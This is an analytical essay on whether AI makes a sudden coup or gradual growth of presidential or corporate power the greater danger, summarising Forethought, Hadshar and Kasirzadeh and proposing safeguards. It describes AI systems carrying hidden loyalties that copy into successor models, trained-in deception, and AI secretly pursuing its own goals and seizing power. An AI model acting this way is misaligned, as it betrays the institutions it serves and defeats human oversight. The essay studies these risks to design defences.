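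AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. He could have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next, until systems loyal to him were running part of the army. In April 2025 Forethought described the deception that developers could then train into AI as basic and easy to discover, but expected more capable AI to make it much harder to find.

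The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which could help one person plan, persuade, design weapons or break into computers far better than anyone else. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) compares this with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with enough AI workers could attempt a project on that scale without convincing anyone that it was a good idea.

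The plotter might not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

### Objections and later work

Coups almost never happen in stable democracies. Forethought reports more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, but they tend to occur in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. The underlying dataset contains 457 attempts, so about half succeeded, which suggests that refusal to cooperate is not a very reliable defense once a coup is under way. Stable democracies seem to be safe mainly because hardly anyone tries. If would-be plotters hold back because they expect nobody to follow them, AI could remove that obstacle, but it changes less if their reason is that they can win power lawfully.

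An army also can't replace its soldiers with robots overnight. Congress would have to pay for the robots over several budgets, and officers, contractors and legislators would all know about them. A sudden seizure with AI would therefore usually need years of visible preparation. But the checks would work poorly against this preparation, because each step would look like lawful procurement. Hidden loyalties or a company secretly building its own weapons in automated factories would avoid this exposure, but both require much more advanced technology.

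Detection of hidden loyalties may also improve. Forethought accepts that auditors might find them by testing a system on a vast range of inputs, examining its internal activity or searching its training data. But it worries that a company might deny auditors the access they need, or have much better AI than they do.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Forethought suggests that if the systems were secretly pursuing their own goals, a coup might succeed for a while and the systems might then take power themselves. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but the public would still have no protection from a reckless one.

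Hadshar has since put more emphasis on slower routes to concentrated power. Her profile, updated in December 2025, treats power grabs as one of three routes, alongside extreme wealth and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she said she was still very concerned about military coups but expected "messier and more continuous dynamics" to matter a lot. She added that if AI stopped improving, she would worry only about moderate concentrations of power, within the historical range. The case for taking AI-enabled coups seriously therefore depends on a forecast of much better AI.

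*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain this well for the day of the coup, when nobody is left to refuse an order. Their explanation is weaker for the months afterwards, when a usurper would still face state governments, rival AI companies and foreign powers. He would probably need a very large technological lead to overcome them all.

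### An argument from American history

Someone who accepts much of both accounts of the presidency might conclude that seizure is the smaller danger:

1. Checks have reversed flagrant abuses of presidential power.
2. Checks have left most structural gains in presidential power in place.
3. AI will leave the checks working about as well as before.
4. A sudden seizure would be a flagrant abuse, so it is a lesser worry than accretion.

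The claim about flagrant abuses is broadly true, but even the quick reversal of Truman's steel seizure took eight weeks. A coup may succeed or fail in a day, before a court could hear a case or a committee call a witness. The people who can stop it in time are mostly those ordered to carry it out.

Past reversals also depended on presidents obeying when they lost, but someone trying to take power outside the constitutional order has already decided not to obey.

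No American president has tried to take power with the army, so there is little direct evidence of how well checks would stop a sudden seizure. The closest case came after the 2020 election, when Trump tried to stay in office despite losing. Senior Justice Department officials told him they would resign if he appointed a more compliant acting attorney general, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes. The attempt failed largely because officials wouldn't cooperate. This is the best American evidence that a seizure would fail, but it rests on officials' refusal to cooperate, which is the check AI could weaken most.

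The claim that presidents keep their structural gains is roughly right for war and emergency powers. Civil service reform and the end of *Chevron* deference are exceptions, but both took decades. To compare accretion with a sudden seizure using AI, we also have to consider how much harm each could do and whether anyone could undo it. Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI could stay in power indefinitely. A small chance of that could matter more than a near certainty that some future president will misuse an emergency statute.

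### Whether AI leaves the checks as they are

The argument depends most on its premise that AI leaves the checks working. Hadshar doubts this because the checks "were designed for much more even levels of capabilities", in a world that runs on human labour. AI's effect would probably differ greatly between checks.

Officials and soldiers are the check most exposed to AI, because a president who replaces them with it also removes their power to refuse orders. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that officials who might have opposed a head of state could already have lost their jobs to AI, and that the systems replacing them might have no good way to report wrongdoing. Reporters would also lose sources when these people were replaced.

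Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Even the marshals who enforce federal court orders are part of the Justice Department. If the AI systems that run an agency followed only the president's orders, they would keep carrying out a policy after a judge had declared it unlawful. Designers could prevent this by making the systems obey court orders automatically, but someone would have to require that design before the dispute began.

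Congress might keep more of its strength, because data centres and robots cost money. That depends on whether the software that makes payments stays within the spending limits Congress has set. State officials would also remain outside the president's control, unless the states adopted AI systems that he or a company could influence.

The premise is therefore probably false as a lasting claim. It is closer to the truth today, because the United States still relies on human soldiers and mostly human officials. American history is a reasonable guide to the risk of a coup over the next few years, but it will become a worse guide as AI takes over jobs in which people can now refuse orders.

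Rejecting the premise weakens the reason for ranking accretion above seizure, but it doesn't prove that seizure is the greater danger. The mechanisms Rozenshtein describes suggest that the same changes would also make accretion harder to resist.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a related distinction about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

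In her decisive case, a superintelligent system, rather than a human plotter, takes control of the world's resources to pursue the wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. That single system reaches almost everything, and nothing resists it effectively. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage in one part makes the damage in others worse.

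Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, governments watch everyone, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Riots, economic collapse and war follow, though a healthier society might have recovered from the attack.

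A slow process can therefore end suddenly. A historian who looked only at the blackout would call the catastrophe abrupt, although decades of damage had made it possible. Similarly, years of small changes could leave the checks on presidential power too weak to resist one bold act.

Her graph of the accumulative path zigzags, as society partly recovers several times but becomes more fragile overall. American history might look similar if courts and Congress corrected the abuses in one scandal after another while presidential power kept growing. Each correction would be real, but people could take too much comfort from it.

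Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about how fast crises can spread, but most of those economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Accretion of presidential power poses the same difficulty, because nobody can say how many lawful steps would make a seizure likely to succeed.

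### When accretion prepares a seizure

One of Forethought's scenarios combines accretion with sudden seizure. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gains personal access to its best systems. He uses them to help his party win large majorities and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can stop him. Dissolving it is a flagrant act, but much of what made it possible could have looked lawful.

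A sudden seizure can also come before gradual accretion. Hadshar writes that a power grab might be a step towards extreme concentration of power or the final step. A general who seized a single government would still have to extend his control to companies and other countries.

An example with invented numbers shows how much accretion could matter to someone who worries only about coups. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody attempts a seizure over a certain period, and a 90% chance that the checks stop it. The risk of a successful seizure is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If accretion lowers the chance of stopping it to 60%, the risk quadruples to 5% × 40%, or 2%, even though an attempt is no more likely than before.

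| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Chance of stopping it | Risk of a successful seizure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong checks | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Accretion weakens the checks | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Weak checks also encourage attempts | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| The president has little need to attempt a seizure | 1% | 60% | 0.4% |

Suppose there is an even chance that accretion weakens the checks this much, and that it doesn't change the number of attempts. The overall risk is then 1.25%, halfway between 0.5% and 2%. Preventing the accretion would lower it to 0.5%, removing three fifths of the risk without any measure aimed specifically at coups.

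In the table's last row, the president has so much lawful power that he rarely has a reason to break the law to get more. The risk of a seizure is lower than it was under strong checks, but the country is not safer from domination by one person. A falling risk of seizure can therefore be misleading if presidential power is growing at the same time.

### Decades of change in a few years

Accretion has been slow in the past, but AI could speed it up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become a large one. If two groups are on the same growth path and one is slightly ahead, its proportional lead stays constant under exponential growth but widens if the growth rate keeps rising. The leader may then be able to make a temporary advantage permanent.

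For example, suppose group A is always one year ahead of group B. If both grow at 3% a year, A's output is always 3% larger. Now suppose each group's output equals 100 divided by the number of years it has left before growth reaches some physical limit. When B has ten years left, A has nine, so B's output is 10 and A's is about 11.1, which is 11% larger. When B has two years left, A has one, so B's output is 50 and A's is 100. A's output is now twice as large, although A is still only one year ahead.

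*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this reasoning to countries and companies, but it could also apply to branches of government. If the executive adopts each new AI system a year before Congress does, the delay matters little while progress is steady, but much more if a single year brings very large improvements.

Checks on the president would still operate on their usual timetable. If AI compressed forty years' growth in presidential power into four, voters would have one presidential election in which to object instead of ten. The process would be as quick as some seizures, but every step might still be lawful, which is what makes accretion hard to challenge.

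This may not happen. Hadshar accepts that an explosion in AI capabilities might never start, or might end quickly and let others catch up. Competition might also put strong systems in many hands. Governments also take a long time to buy and install software, so the federal bureaucracy could change much more slowly than the technology.

### When the actor is a company

American history is mostly a guide to what presidents do, but the person who gains control through AI might run a company. Hadshar tells a deliberately stylised story in which a fictional firm, Apex AI, builds AI in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a classified council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block an Apex merger, but the council's economic models,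 which run on Apex systems, predict a disaster, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its merger partner could take over the council openly, but they already get what they want.

In this story, power accretes without a seizure, and the president is among those who lose it, though elections continue. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar country, where voters choose between candidates offering better state benefits while a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of sight.

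Voters can remove a president and Congress can impeach one, but neither has that power over a company's chief executive. The government can regulate a company, break it up or stop buying from it, and the executive branch does most of this. A president is therefore one of the main checks on a company. An AI company can also sometimes check a president, as Anthropic tried to do when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

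This complicates the remedy that the imperial presidency account suggests, because a law that weakened presidents in every respect could leave the government less able to stop a dangerous company. It would make more sense to let the executive inspect AI companies while barring any president from exclusive use of their best systems. Even this would not be enough if a president and a company worked together, since each would have a reason not to restrain the other.

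### Safeguards for each model

Safeguards against a sudden seizure have to work within hours, so they must be in place beforehand. Forethought's main military proposal is that no single person should command enough AI systems to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of weapons, or an order to a large group could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The armed forces should also buy from several suppliers, who should not all rely on the same company's AI to design their products. A simple off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement would be a last resort.

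Other proposals concern the companies that build the models. Outside auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, and security rules would stop even the most senior executives from secretly altering them. All these measures have drawbacks. Requiring several approvals could slow a response to a real attack, and companies may resist showing outsiders their code and training data.

Systems that refuse illegal orders would help too, but a coup is likely to involve a dispute about what the law is. Designers might tell the systems to accept whatever a supreme court decides. Forethought objects that the court could then stage its own coup. If today's judges announced that they now held all legislative and executive power, soldiers would probably ignore them, but a perfectly obedient AI system would comply.

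Countering accretion requires slower and more routine measures, such as expiry dates and a clear right to sue over government AI. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For the presidency, an auditor could report to Congress each year on which posts the executive had automated, which data it had combined and which emergency powers it was using, so that all the steps were reviewed together.

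| Safeguard | Against sudden seizure | Against accretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several people must approve large military operations by AI | Strong, if one person cannot change the rule | Little effect |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Useful, if auditors get full access | Little effect when loyalty to the president is open |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Strong where the law is clear | Weak, because most steps are lawful |
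| Expiry dates on powers and systems | Little effect | Strong, because inaction favours Congress |
| A right to sue over government AI | Usually too slow | Useful when someone can show a harm |
| Strong AI for Congress and auditors | Reduces one person's advantage | Helps them find patterns in many small acts |

Some measures against a superintelligent system that nobody controls could make it easier for a leader to seize power. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised controls modelled on those for nuclear weapons. These make sense against an uncontrolled system, but putting the strongest AI under one authority could give a leader the exclusive access he needs. Forethought advises against a single national AI project for this reason, unless other risks make it necessary. It accepts that such a project could improve security and reduce reckless competition between companies.

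Sharing capable AI with Congress and independent auditors helps against both dangers, as does keeping people in the jobs where refusal matters most. But a president could undo many of these arrangements. Forethought hopes that contracts will be hard to change and that powerful people will accept limits because they don't know who will be in charge later. Its example of this restraint is the two-term custom, which failed in 1940. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that contracts are not secure either.

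A statute would be harder for a president to remove, but he would normally have to sign it first. Congress may have its best chance of enacting one when the governing party expects to lose the next election, as in 1883.
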